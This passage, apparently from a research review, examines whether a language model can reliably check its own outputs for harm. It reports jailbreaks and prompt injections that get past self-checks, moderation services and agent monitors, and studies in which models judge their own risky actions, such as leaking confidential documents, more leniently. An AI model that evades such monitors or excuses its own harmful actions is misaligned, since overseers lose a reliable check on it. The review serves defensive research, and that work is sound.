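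Aiming a prompt at both the generator and the judge usually weakened the attack on the generator. Vicuna's breach rate fell from 95% to 67% or 80%, depending on what the judge read. Llama 2's fell from 45% to 23% in one condition but rose to 48% in the other. Brown and colleagues argue that even an attacked self-check is better than no check. This is clearly true for Vicuna, where at worst 67% of attacks got past the whole pipeline, compared with 95% for the undefended generator. For Llama 2, the check can make almost no difference. In an appendix, three sets of prompts aimed at both roles got 44%, 35% and 20% of requests past the whole pipeline, compared with 45% for prompts aimed only at the generator with no judge. Brown and colleagues also say that stronger attacks than theirs are possible.

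### The same answers with other judges

For some of the tests, Brown and colleagues had several judges screen Vicuna's answers. The table covers three tests in which the prompts targeted both roles and the judge read both the prompt and the answer. Each cell gives the number of harmful answers the judge passed, with its conditional miss rate in brackets.

| Judge | Test 1 (57 breaches) | Test 2 (30 breaches) | Test 3 (43 breaches) |
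|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna (self-check) | 49 (86%) | 2 (7%) | 21 (49%) |
| GPT-4 | 1 (2%) | 1 (3%) | 10 (23%) |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 57 (100%) | 30 (100%) | 43 (100%) |
| Microsoft Azure's moderation service | 57 (100%) | 28 (93%) | 42 (98%) |
| Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service | 47 (82%) | 18 (60%) | 30 (70%) |

GPT-4's advantage in the first test could come from being a different model, from being a much more capable one, or from the fact that nobody had attacked it. The number of breaches is identical for all five judges within a test, so they almost certainly screened the same answers. But Brown and colleagues had prepared the prompts that produced those answers against Vicuna as both generator and judge, so the text was tuned to mislead Vicuna rather than GPT-4. They could not have run the same attack on GPT-4, because the automated search needs access to a model's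 internals, which OpenAI does not release.

Two tests of Llama Guard 2, a guard model that Meta built on Llama 3, give some idea of what happens when the attacker does prepare for a different judge. It read both the prompt and the answer in each test. Under the conditions of Test 1, it missed 12 of 72 harmful answers (17%), while Vicuna's self-check missed 86%. The other judges had only 57 harmful answers to screen, which suggests that Brown and colleagues had prepared separate prompts against Llama Guard 2. In the other test, they tuned text against it and it missed 28 of 44 harmful answers (64%), while Vicuna's self-check missed 26% in the corresponding run. The two judges screened different answers both times, so neither result establishes which is harder to defeat.

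The moderation services did badly even though they have nothing in common with Vicuna's weights. OpenAI's passed every harmful answer in all three tests. It had also passed 86 of Vicuna's 95 harmful answers (91%) when the prompts targeted the generator alone, so the text aimed at the judge explains little of its failure. It was simply poor at recognising this kind of material. (Some of the paper's figures for these services are hard to believe. On prompts alone, Azure's service reportedly flagged all 100 harmless requests with a tuned suffix, but the appendix scores imply that it flagged only about three of the 100 harmful ones. A moderation service should not be more likely to block a request because it is harmless, so one of those numbers is probably a mistake.)

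### Kinds of manipulation that a self-check handles badly

Brown and colleagues tested only suffixes, and both models they used for self-checks date from 2023. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven kinds of jailbreak on three models released in 2024. The paper proposes a new defence and compares it with existing ones, including the self-check from *LLM Self Defense*. None of the seven attacks was designed to mislead a judge.

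Each cell below shows the attack success rate without the self-check, then with it, and in brackets the conditional miss rate estimated from those two rates. The estimate assumes that the generator behaved the same way in both runs.

| Kind of manipulation | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless suffix | 12% → 0% (0%) | 22% → 8% (36%) | 22% → 8% (36%) |
| Readable prompt evolved by software | 96% → 2% (2%) | 94% → 28% (30%) | 60% → 6% (10%) |
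| Request reworded by another model | 66% → 28% (42%) | 36% → 6% (17%) | 24% → 2% (8%) |
| Request inside a harmless-looking task | 100% → 38% (38%) | 100% → 40% (40%) | 90% → 8% (9%) |
| Fictional scene | 96% → 18% (19%) | 92% → 26% (28%) | 70% → 2% (3%) |
| Variations on known jailbreak templates | 52% → 2% (4%) | 24% → 12% (50%) | 30% → 0% (0%) |
| Request disguised as code | 96% → 86% (90%) | 100% → 82% (82%) | 100% → 26% (26%) |

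Averaged over the seven attacks, the self-check caught about 66% of the breaches on Gemma 2, 57% on Qwen 2.5 and 87% on Llama 3.1. These rates are well below the 98% reported in *LLM Self Defense*, even though the attacks did not target the judge.

Some of the misses are artefacts of the scoring, which again relies on refusal phrases. Ding and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). In the suffix test on Llama 3.1, answers from the self-checked system averaged 1.08, so nearly all of them must have been harmless and the 36% figure is far too high. The ratings give more support to the results for code, where answers after the self-check still averaged 3.36 on Gemma 2 and 4.10 on Qwen 2.5, though only 1.78 on Llama 3.1.

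The check also lowered the models' accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with nothing harmful to block, by 6 to 19 percentage points. Ding and colleagues don't break down this loss, but the obvious explanation is that the judge wrongly flagged correct answers as harmful and withheld them.

The misses on code don't necessarily mean that the disguise misled the judge in the same way as the generator. The answer to a request disguised as code tends to be code too, so the judge sees the harmful content in an unfamiliar form, and another small model might miss it just as often. GPT-4o's high ratings on Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 mean that it recognised harm in many of the answers that the self-check had passed. But GPT-4o is far more capable than either model, so its ratings can't show whether the self-check failed because it shares a weakness with the generator or because small models in general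 have trouble recognising harm in this form.

### When the judge reads the jailbreak itself

The argument should be strongest when the judge receives the same prompt that broke the generator, because the same weights then process the same text in both roles. Ding and colleagues also tested this case and found that the models did much better as judges than as generators. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 100% of the fictional-scene prompts harmful when asked to judge them, but resisted only 34% when asked to answer them. Of 500 prompts that looked like harmless tasks, Qwen 2.5 7B labelled 84% harmful and resisted 8%.

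*SDGO* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, extended the comparison to seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model received 500 prompts that hid a harmful request inside a harmless-looking task. Almost every model recognised far more of them as a judge than it resisted as a generator. Qwen 2.5 72B recognised all 500 but resisted only 21%. The most common outcome was that a model judged a request harmful and still gave a harmful answer. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025, are the newest models in any of the self-check experiments described here. The newest judges that read answers are the three 2024 models in the table above, and for prompts aimed at both roles there are results only for Vicuna and Llama 2.

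*SDGO* also reports how often each role failed when the other did not, for two models facing four kinds of jailbreak on each of two sets of requests. These figures are enough to calculate ρ, the correlation between the generator's failures and the judge's. The joint-breach formula applies because both roles face the same prompts.

| Model and request set | Generator breached | Judge missed | Both failed | Conditional miss rate | ρ |
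|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench | 34% | 28% | 13% | 38% | 0.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, AdvBench | 81% | 25% | 19% | 23% | −0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MaliciousInstruct | 28% | 19% | 5% | 18% | −0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MaliciousInstruct | 51% | 35% | 23% | 45% | 0.22 |

Two of the four correlations are modestly positive and two are close to zero. If a single weakness in the weights explained both kinds of failure, the correlations should be much higher and more consistent. Llama 3.1 also failed in the opposite way on 15% of the AdvBench prompts, which it refused as a generator but did not recognise as harmful when acting as a judge.

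The calculation uses rounded percentages. It also pools different jailbreaks, so even the positive values could reflect one kind of jailbreak being hard for both roles. The paper gives no false-positive rate for the judges, and a judge that labeled nearly everything harmful would also look independent of its generator.

Ding and colleagues exploited the gap between the two roles by training each model with its own verdicts as the reward, so that it learned to refuse whatever it would judge harmful. On MaliciousInstruct, attacks on the trained Qwen 2.5 succeeded 3% of the time, down from 51%. The model no longer gave harmful answers to requests that it judged harmful, so the judge missed essentially all of the remaining breaches, compared with 45% before training. The estimate for the trained model rests on only a handful of prompts. The trained model is much safer, but a self-check that reads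 the prompt would now add almost no protection. Developers who train a generator to refuse everything its judge would flag should expect the judge to miss the failures that remain.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

The gap between judging and answering may arise because models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied three open models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B. They recorded each model's internal activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the model begins its answer. At the first point, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, and at the second, mainly by whether the model was going to refuse.

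A direction here is the difference between the average activations of two groups of prompts. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the first point and a refusal direction from the second. The two directions are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of around 0.1 on Llama 2, where 1 would mean identical directions.

To test whether the two directions have different effects, they added each to the model's activations while it processed harmless requests. Both could make the model refuse, with refusal rates on Llama 3 of up to 94% for the harmfulness direction and 100% for the refusal direction. They then appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction pushed the model from "No" towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left the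 answer at "No".

That second task is very close to a self-check on a prompt. The experiment suggests that a jailbreak that weakens only the refusal signal should leave the model's verdict on the same text intact, while one that weakens the harmfulness signal should also make the verdict less accurate. Zhao and colleagues found that suffixes and jailbreak templates mostly suppressed refusal, and in many cases the harmfulness signal stayed high. Persuasion, in which the attacker rewords the request to make it sound justified, sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal to the level of harmless text.

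They also built a detector, Latent Guard, from the harmfulness signal and ran it on prompts that had already breached each model. The share of these prompts it missed is the internal signal's miss rate, given that the prompt has already breached the model.

| Generator | Detector | Missed: suffix | Missed: persuasion | Missed: template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Latent Guard | 0% | 58% | 0% |
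| Llama 2 | Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 100% | 24% |
| Llama 3 | Latent Guard | 9% | 35% | 0% |
| Llama 3 | Llama Guard 3 | 1% | 93% | 50% |
| Qwen 2 | Latent Guard | 0% | 25% | 47% |
| Qwen 2 | Llama Guard 3 | 2% | 82% | 9% |

Persuasive prompts weakened the signal most in two of the three models. But Llama Guard 3, a separate model, missed even more of them, so the high miss rates for persuasion are not good evidence of a weakness specific to the generator's own weights. Latent Guard reads activations and produces no written verdict, so a self-check could do better or worse on the same prompts. The test also included no prompts tuned against Latent Guard. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, an attack aimed at a similar probe reduced its detection rate to zero.

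Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, repeated this kind of analysis on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and followed the two signals into the answer itself. They compared successful jailbreaks of three kinds:

- Role-play suppressed the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal intact.
- Rewording by another model suppressed the harmfulness signal. The refusal signal was active, and the analysis doesn't really explain why the model complied anyway.
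- Disguise as code suppressed both signals, so the prompt looked much like a harmless one.

The harmfulness signal came back once the model was writing its answer. It was about as strong for role-play and rewording as for an ordinary harmful answer, and noticeably weaker for code, though still distinguishable from the signal for harmless text. Chua and colleagues conclude that a model can recognise harmful content while producing it, but that the signal comes too late to change the course of the answer.

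This fits the self-check results by type of manipulation quite well. For reworded requests, a judge that reads the finished answer has a signal that was missing when the model read the prompt, and it missed 8% of the answers on Llama 3.1 and 17% on Qwen 2.5. The code disguise left the weakest signal in the answer, and the self-check missed 26% on Llama 3.1 and 82% on Qwen 2.5. However, the match covers only three kinds of jailbreak in two small models, and Chua and colleagues measured activations while the model was writing, not verdicts from a second run. Nobody has yet shown that a weak signal during generation causes the later miss.

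If the account is right, step 2 of the argument holds for only some manipulations. Whether a prompt that breaks the generator also breaks the self-check depends on which of the two signals it suppresses, so shared weights alone don't guarantee that both fail.

### Attacks that change the weights

An attacker with access to an open model can retrain it instead of writing a prompt. Results are mixed even in this case, which seems ideal for the one-weakness argument because the generator and the judge both run on the altered weights. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) compared Qwen and Llama models that had lost their refusals in three different ways, and asked each to rate how harmful a set of requests was and how strongly a safe assistant should refuse them.

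Models altered by reinforcement learning reliably carried out the harmful requests, but rated them about as severely as the original models did. Models altered by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, lost most of this judgement along with their refusals. Removing the refusal direction from the weights changed Llama's ratings little and Qwen's moderately.

Zhao and colleagues had also fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful examples and found the internal harmfulness signal almost unchanged even as the models began to comply. The two findings may be compatible, because one concerns an internal signal and the other a stated rating, and the amount of training may have differed. A self-check depends on the stated verdict, so if fine-tuning destroys that verdict but leaves the internal signal in place, the developer could detect the harm only by reading the activations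 directly.

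## Whether a model is more lenient towards its own output

A self-check can miss harm even when no prompt has manipulated the judge. If a model is more lenient towards its own text, it may pass a harmful answer that it would have blocked from another source.

Research on this question deals with three different things:

- *Self-recognition* is the ability to identify one's own text. A model reads two summaries of a news article and picks out the one it wrote.
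- *Self-preference* is a tendency to rate one's own text above equally good text by others. A model gives its own summary the higher score even though human readers find the two equally good.
- *Self-attribution bias* concerns a single text or action. A model rates the risk of a command as 8 out of 10 when a user pastes it in, but as 4 when the same command appears in the model's own previous message.

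Self-recognition does no harm by itself, though it may contribute to self-preference and self-attribution bias. Self-preference is hard to measure because the texts being compared may differ in quality. Measuring self-attribution bias avoids this problem because the text stays the same and only its apparent author changes.

### The same action, presented as the model's own

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge identical actions in three formats. In the baseline format, the action appeared in a user's message at the start of a new conversation, usually with no author given. In the previous-turn format, it appeared as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

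They tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. (They give the number of models as 10 but list 11.) There were four main tasks:

- Models wrote patches, or proposed code changes, for real software issues and then rated how correct the patches were. The projects' own tests showed which patches worked.
- Models wrote patches for code in which the experimenters had planted comments, posing as notes from the maintainers, that asked for something insecure. The models then rated the security risk or decided whether to approve the patch.
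- Models played an office assistant that could leak confidential documents by email, and rated the risk of what the assistant had done.
- Models rated the risk of actions in 200 computer-use scenarios written in advance, half of them involving phishing or scam emails.

The planted comments are prompt injections, and Khullar and colleagues kept only the patches in which the injection had worked. The share of these patches that the judge approves is therefore a conditional miss rate. In one setting, the judge was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the format implied that the judge had written it. The ratio doesn't show how many insecure patches the judge approved, since a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 15% to 75% are both fivefold. The same model judged the patches in both formats, so shared weights alone can't explain the increase.

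Part of the increase could still come from ordinary manipulation. A model that has just written the patch has also read the planted comment, which may influence the rating too if it is still in the conversation. This can't be the whole explanation, because the bias also appeared in the correctness task, which had no planted comments.

In that task, the baseline ratings separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. The ratings of failing patches rose more than those of working ones, so a stricter threshold would recover only part of the loss and would reject more good patches. If all the ratings had risen by the same amount, the AUROC would not have changed, and a developer could have compensated by requiring a higher score.

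In the email task, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the baseline format, but rated the same leak 0 when it appeared to be its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before answering did not consistently reduce the bias.

### Why tests on other models' outputs miss the problem

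Khullar and colleagues call an evaluation on-policy when the judge rates something it has just generated, and off-policy when the action comes from another model, a person or a fixed test set. They had models rate their own and each other's patches in both the baseline and the self-attributed formats. The bias was largest when the judge had actually written the patch, and it often disappeared when another model had written it.

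The judge must be responding to something in its own work, because a follow-up question that simply invited more generous ratings should have raised the scores of every patch. Khullar and colleagues infer that the judge recognises its own work in some way. They compare the effect to commitment bias, people's tendency to defend a course of action because they chose it, but leave the mechanism inside the model for future research. It may be that a patch in another model's style makes the implied authorship less convincing.

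This matters for testing because developers usually evaluate a judge on a fixed set of examples. On patches written by another model, both self-attributed formats had an AUROC of 0.99, as good as the baseline's on the model's own patches. A developer who saw only those results would conclude that asking a follow-up question in the same conversation works well, and might set the approval threshold too low for the model's own work.

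The size of this gap is uncertain because the two sets of ratings came from different judges. GPT-5 rated its own patches, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave the off-policy ratings of GPT-5's patches. The wider set of tests, in which each judge rated patches from many models, is better evidence that authorship affects the ratings.

The pattern also has exceptions. Models showed some self-attribution bias in the 200 prewritten computer-use scenarios, none of which they had generated. When they rated the harmfulness of prewritten essays, seven of ten models were harsher on essays attributed to themselves, although the paper's text describes leniency as the more common result. The average shift ranged from 0.74 points more lenient for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points harsher for Gemma 3 27B.

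### Self-preference and the quality objection

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models such as GPT-4 could recognise their own summaries and favoured them. The better a model was at recognising its own text, the more strongly it preferred that text. Fine-tuning intensified both effects, according to the review of this work in *Breaking the Mirror* (2025).

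A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, warn that without an independent measure of quality, researchers can mistake a real difference between answers for bias. To measure quality independently, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores with "gold" judgements that stand in for the answers' actual quality, and *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses tasks with checkable answers. Much of stronger models' apparent preference for their own answers reflected better quality, but judges also favoured their own answers in cases where those answers were wrong.

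A model's measured bias towards its own output can change sign depending on whose scores are used for comparison. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), a study of models that assess the risk of doing business with merchants, GPT-5.1 scored its own work 0.33 points below the scores that other models gave it. The difference from human experts' scores was only 0.01, so GPT-5.1 looked harsh on itself mainly because the other models were generous.

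Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious objection in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* A model that got a question wrong probably can't tell which of two answers is right, so it may choose its own wrong answer by guessing. To test this, they took questions that the judge had answered wrongly and replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer. If the judge chose its own wrong answer more often than the replacement, that would be evidence of self-preference.

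They applied this control to four earlier studies, with 16 models and nine datasets, and it removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The remainder varied a lot between models. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers with an average probability of 65%, which was 23 percentage points more than it gave to another model's wrong answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the excess was under one point. GPT-4, one of the models in the original finding, gave its own inferior news summaries 18 to 23 points less support than it gave other models' inferior summaries, though these results rest on only 59 and 104 cases.

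In the studies that Roytburg and colleagues re-examined, judges chose between two answers, whereas a safety judge usually gives a yes or no on a single answer. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested a task closer to safety judging, in which judges decided whether an answer met a specific requirement. For each judge, they divided the miss rate on its own failures by its average miss rate on the failures of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

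| Judge | Following instructions | Passing code tests | Medical chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

Software could check the requirements in the first two columns exactly. The medical column is less certain, because it used a majority vote of five models as the ground truth. Pombal and colleagues note that this probably hides some of the bias, since the voting models came from the same families as the judges.

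GPT-5's high ratio of 20 doesn't necessarily mean that it favours itself. Strong models fail mainly on the hardest problems, and a model that misunderstood a problem when writing the code is likely to misunderstand it again when judging the code. Weaker models also fail on easy problems, where GPT-5 can spot the mistake. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists after they control for difficulty, but the ratios in the table are not adjusted for difficulty.

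The result is troubling for a self-check under either explanation, because the judge misses more of the failures it has to catch. The remedy may depend on the explanation, since hiding who wrote the output could reduce favouritism but would not correct a misunderstanding.

### Verdicts on harm

Most of this research is about the quality of answers. There is less evidence on whether models are more lenient towards their own harmful answers, and the findings are mixed.

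*CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges. Judges were modestly less likely to call an answer unacceptable if it came from their own model family, after controlling for how strict each judge was and how often each generator failed. Favouritism would produce this result, but so would training the generator and the judge to share their developer's view of what is acceptable.

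In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025), the small open models SmolLM2 and GLM-4 counted nearly all of their own family's responses to harmful requests as refusals, including some that a ChatGPT-5 judge marked as compliance. With models stripped of their refusal behaviour, several judges made the opposite mistake and overlooked refusals. These errors look more like general inaccuracy than leniency.

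*MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests models as mental health counsellors, reports no sign of self-preference. GPT-4o-mini and a Gemini judge agreed about as often on replies from GPT-3.5 (60%) as on replies from Gemini 2.5 (62%). This is weak evidence against the bias, because agreement rates don't measure which judge was more lenient when the two disagreed.

*Holographic Invariant Storage* (Scrivens, 2026) seems to provide a stronger contrary case. It proposes a way to remind a model of its safety instructions during long conversations. An appendix covers 270 scripted conversations, each containing 14 unsafe requests, with three small models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B). Scrivens reports that "self-judge" verdicts agreed with those of a different model on 78.8% of responses.

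| Responses from | Other judge | Rated safe by "self-judge" | Rated safe by other judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama | Qwen | 69–84% | 94–99% |
| Qwen | Llama | 88% | 73–75% |

The other judge was much more lenient towards two of the three generators and stricter towards the third. If Qwen is generally a lenient judge and Llama a strict one, the same pattern would appear whichever model wrote the responses. The appendix also has no human labels to show which verdicts were right.

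More basically, it seems that no model judged its own responses. Scrivens describes classifying the responses in the main experiment by matching keywords, to keep other language models' biases out of the measurement, and the "self-judge" rates in the appendix match the rates from that keyword classifier almost exactly. The 78.8% therefore seems to be the agreement between a language model and a keyword list, so the comparison shouldn't count as evidence for or against leniency.

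*ADVERSA* (2026) has a more suitable design. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 each judged jailbreak conversations involving all three models, including itself. The study had only 15 conversations, too few to detect a difference, and the paper leaves the question open.

### The stated author, the shared conversation and the severity of the harm

The studies differ in how the judge could identify the output as its own. Khullar and colleagues showed the judge the same insecure patch in a new conversation, labeled as the judge's own work, as another model's work, or with no author. Each judge's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale across the three conditions. Changing the conversation format had a much larger effect.

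Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, appear to contradict this. They had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, so that writing style could not identify the author. The models then rated the selections on a seven-point scale. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the analysis excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections and controlled for selection quality and judge strictness. With labels, all ten judges scored selections marked "your own selection" higher than those marked as another language model's, by 0.43 points on average. Which model had actually made the selection did not significantly affect the scores.

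The two results are closer than they look, because a shift of 0.43 is about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale and half a point is 5% of a scale from 0 to 10. Chae and colleagues collected 4,800 labelled ratings, enough to detect a small effect reliably. In their follow-up on research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by only 0.2 on a ten-point scale and slightly lowered feasibility scores. A label could therefore change a borderline verdict, but it is unlikely to change a risk rating from 9 to 0.

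Judging the answer in the same conversation that produced it seems to matter much more. *LLM Self Defense* pastes the answer into a new request, as the baseline format does, so its self-check should avoid the largest effect that Khullar and colleagues found. A judge that answers a follow-up question in the original conversation would be fully exposed to that effect.

It is unclear whether leniency affects only borderline cases. There is some evidence that it does. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a Gemini judge rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers safe, compared with 18% for GPT-4o, and the paper suggests that the Gemini judge read ambiguous failures as refusals. But Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the email leaks 0 as its own actions, even though they were severe enough that it rated them 9 or 10 in a new conversation. None of these experiments graded a model's own harmful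 answers by severity and then showed each one to the model both in a new conversation and as its own earlier message. Without such a test, a developer can't assume that a self-check within the same conversation will catch even the worst cases.

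## Separating the check from the answer while keeping the same model

A developer using one model as both generator and judge can still change what the judge reads, what it decides and how the software obtains its verdict. Each change makes the two runs less alike and weakens a step of the one-weakness argument. Hiding text from the judge weakens step 3, which assumes that the manipulation or its effect reaches the judge. Giving the judge a different task weakens step 2, which assumes that whatever manipulates the model as a writer also manipulates it as a judge. Further training weakens even step 1, because the judge's weights then differ from the generator's. But most of these changes also deprive the judge of information or skill it needs.

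### A fresh conversation

An attacker can't use earlier turns to prepare a judge that runs in a new conversation. This weakens step 3 and avoids the conversation formats that produced self-attribution bias. But the judge also can't see useful information from earlier turns, such as a harmful aim that the user revealed several messages ago.

Huang and Nonato de Paula (2025), in *Defend LLMs Through Self-Consciousness*, tested a design that does not separate the check from the answer. In a single prompt, they told the model to answer a question, score its own answer for harm from 0 to 10, and print a refusal instead if the score was above zero. They tested seven open models of about 7 billion parameters on 720 harmful prompts that covered a mixture of attack techniques. Mistral withstood 14% of the prompts without the self-check instructions and 94% with them, while Falcon went from 12% to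 only 37%. If the models drafted answers the same way in both runs, the self-rating missed about 7% of Mistral's breaches, 71% of Falcon's, and between 11% and 37% for the other five models.

The generators probably behaved differently, because the instructions also warn the model about harm before it writes anything, so some of the improvement may be ordinary refusal. Huang and Nonato de Paula also report no false-positive rate, which matters because a score of 1 out of 10 is enough to withhold an answer.

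In a stricter version, the model had to write five answers and refuse if any of them scored above zero. This should block more attacks, but the share of attacks that Zephyr withstood fell from 80% to 66%, most likely because the model did not follow the procedure reliably. When the self-check is a separate run, ordinary software starts it and enforces the verdict, so a manipulated generator can't skip the check.

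### Hiding the user's prompt

Hiding the prompt removes the attacker's words, so it also weakens step 3. But without the prompt, the judge is least accurate on answers that are harmful only in light of the request. In the earlier household products example, a judge that reads only the answer gets the same list whether the user wants to store the products safely or to hurt a flatmate. If it blocks that text with probability b, its false-positive rate on such cases is b and its miss rate is 1 − b, so the two always add up to 100%. A more capable model can't do better, because its input is the same in both cases.

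A judge that sees only the answer can miss answers that are harmful only in light of the request. Showing it the request solves this but exposes it to the attacker's text, so which judge misses fewer harmful answers depends partly on how common such answers are. Suppose they make up a share c of all harmful answers, and the answer-only judge passes all of them to avoid blocking ordinary safety advice. If it misses a share m of the other harmful answers, its overall miss rate is c + (1 − c)m.

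When Brown and colleagues aimed prompts only at the generator, Vicuna missed none of its own harmful answers when it read the answer alone, and 3% when it also read the prompt. At those rates, showing the judge the prompt is worthwhile once c, the share of harmful answers that can be recognized only with the prompt, exceeds about 3%. This assumes that the judge does no worse on those answers when it sees the prompt. When the prompts were aimed at both the generator and the judge, showing the judge the prompt was worthwhile even with c at zero.

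Attackers can also elicit answers that look innocent without the request. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes how people testing the company's earlier safeguards did this by getting Claude to answer in coded language. Those safeguards were two guard models, one that read prompts and one that read answers alone. Anthropic replaced them with a single guard model, an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt while the generator is still writing.

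Outside testers, paid by Anthropic for successful attacks, tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight. The testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system and two in 226,000 queries to the new one, about half as many per query. The new system also refused less of Claude's real traffic (0.038%, down from 0.073%).

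This favours showing the judge the prompt, but the evidence is weak. If the two systems were equally robust, the new one would still do this well by chance about a quarter of the time. The new guard model was also larger than the earlier one that read the answers, and the two systems protected different Claude models.

Disguising an answer can make it less useful to the attacker. Anthropic measured two attacks that disguised both the request and the answer. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on a graduate-level science exam from 74% to 32%, and the other cut it to 49%. Neither attack used a code that a reader could understand only by seeing the request, so that kind of disguise could lower the score by a different amount.

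### Hiding the agent's reasoning and what it has read

In a prompt injection, unlike a jailbreak, the manipulation comes from someone other than the user. A developer can therefore show the judge the user's request and hide the web pages, files and other material where an attacker might have placed text.

Claude Code's auto mode separates the check from the answer by limiting what the judge reads. According to Anthropic's engineering post, the software withholds the agent's prose and the results its tools return, so the judge reads only the user's messages and the proposed commands. If a file tells the agent to send the user's passwords to an outside address and the agent tries to do so, the judge never reads the file, but it can still tell that the user didn't ask for the upload.

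The judge can't trace where the agent got its information. If the agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the judge can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for protection against injected text.

The judge did worse on Anthropic's small set of real dangerous actions when it also saw the agent's prose and the tool results. When it saw only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for these variants. The company suspects that the judge did better partly because a shorter record is easier to read, so shielding it may not explain the whole gain.

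The chosen combination missed 17% of those actions and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Hiding the agent's excuses can't correct that mistake, because the judge misread the user's own words.

Hiding the injected text from the judge does not remove its effect on the agent. Anthropic acknowledges that an injection that takes over the agent could also get past the judge. To do so, the attacker would have to steer the agent towards a command that looks harmless and consistent with the request. A separate detector therefore scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attack.

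Google uses a similar design in Chrome, where an agent based on its Gemini models can browse on the user's behalf. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a judge called the User Alignment Critic, also built with Gemini, which can veto any action the agent proposes. The critic receives only a description of the action, not unfiltered web content. Parker concedes that the critic has less context than the agent but argues that approving or rejecting an action is a simpler job. The post gives no miss rate or false-positive rate.

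OpenAI hides less from its reviewer. *Auto-review*, a documentation page for its coding agent Codex, describes a reviewer that is itself a Codex agent. It reads the user's messages and the visible updates, tool calls and tool outputs of the agent it reviews, but not that agent's hidden reasoning. Because it sees the tool outputs, the reviewer can check where a job number came from, but an attacker's text can also reach it through them.

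The prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned for auto mode also covered Codex. Anthropic reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access to the computer and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review. Out of 720 attempts, that is 137 and 42 successes, so about 31% of the attacks that would have worked without Auto-review still succeeded.

That 31% only approximates the reviewer's conditional miss rate. As Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, the reviewer handles only actions that cross the boundary of a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may act freely. The sandbox may have stopped some attacks by itself, and others may have succeeded without reaching the reviewer. The test also can't show whose choice of inputs is better, because the Claude models resisted nearly every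 attack without a judge.

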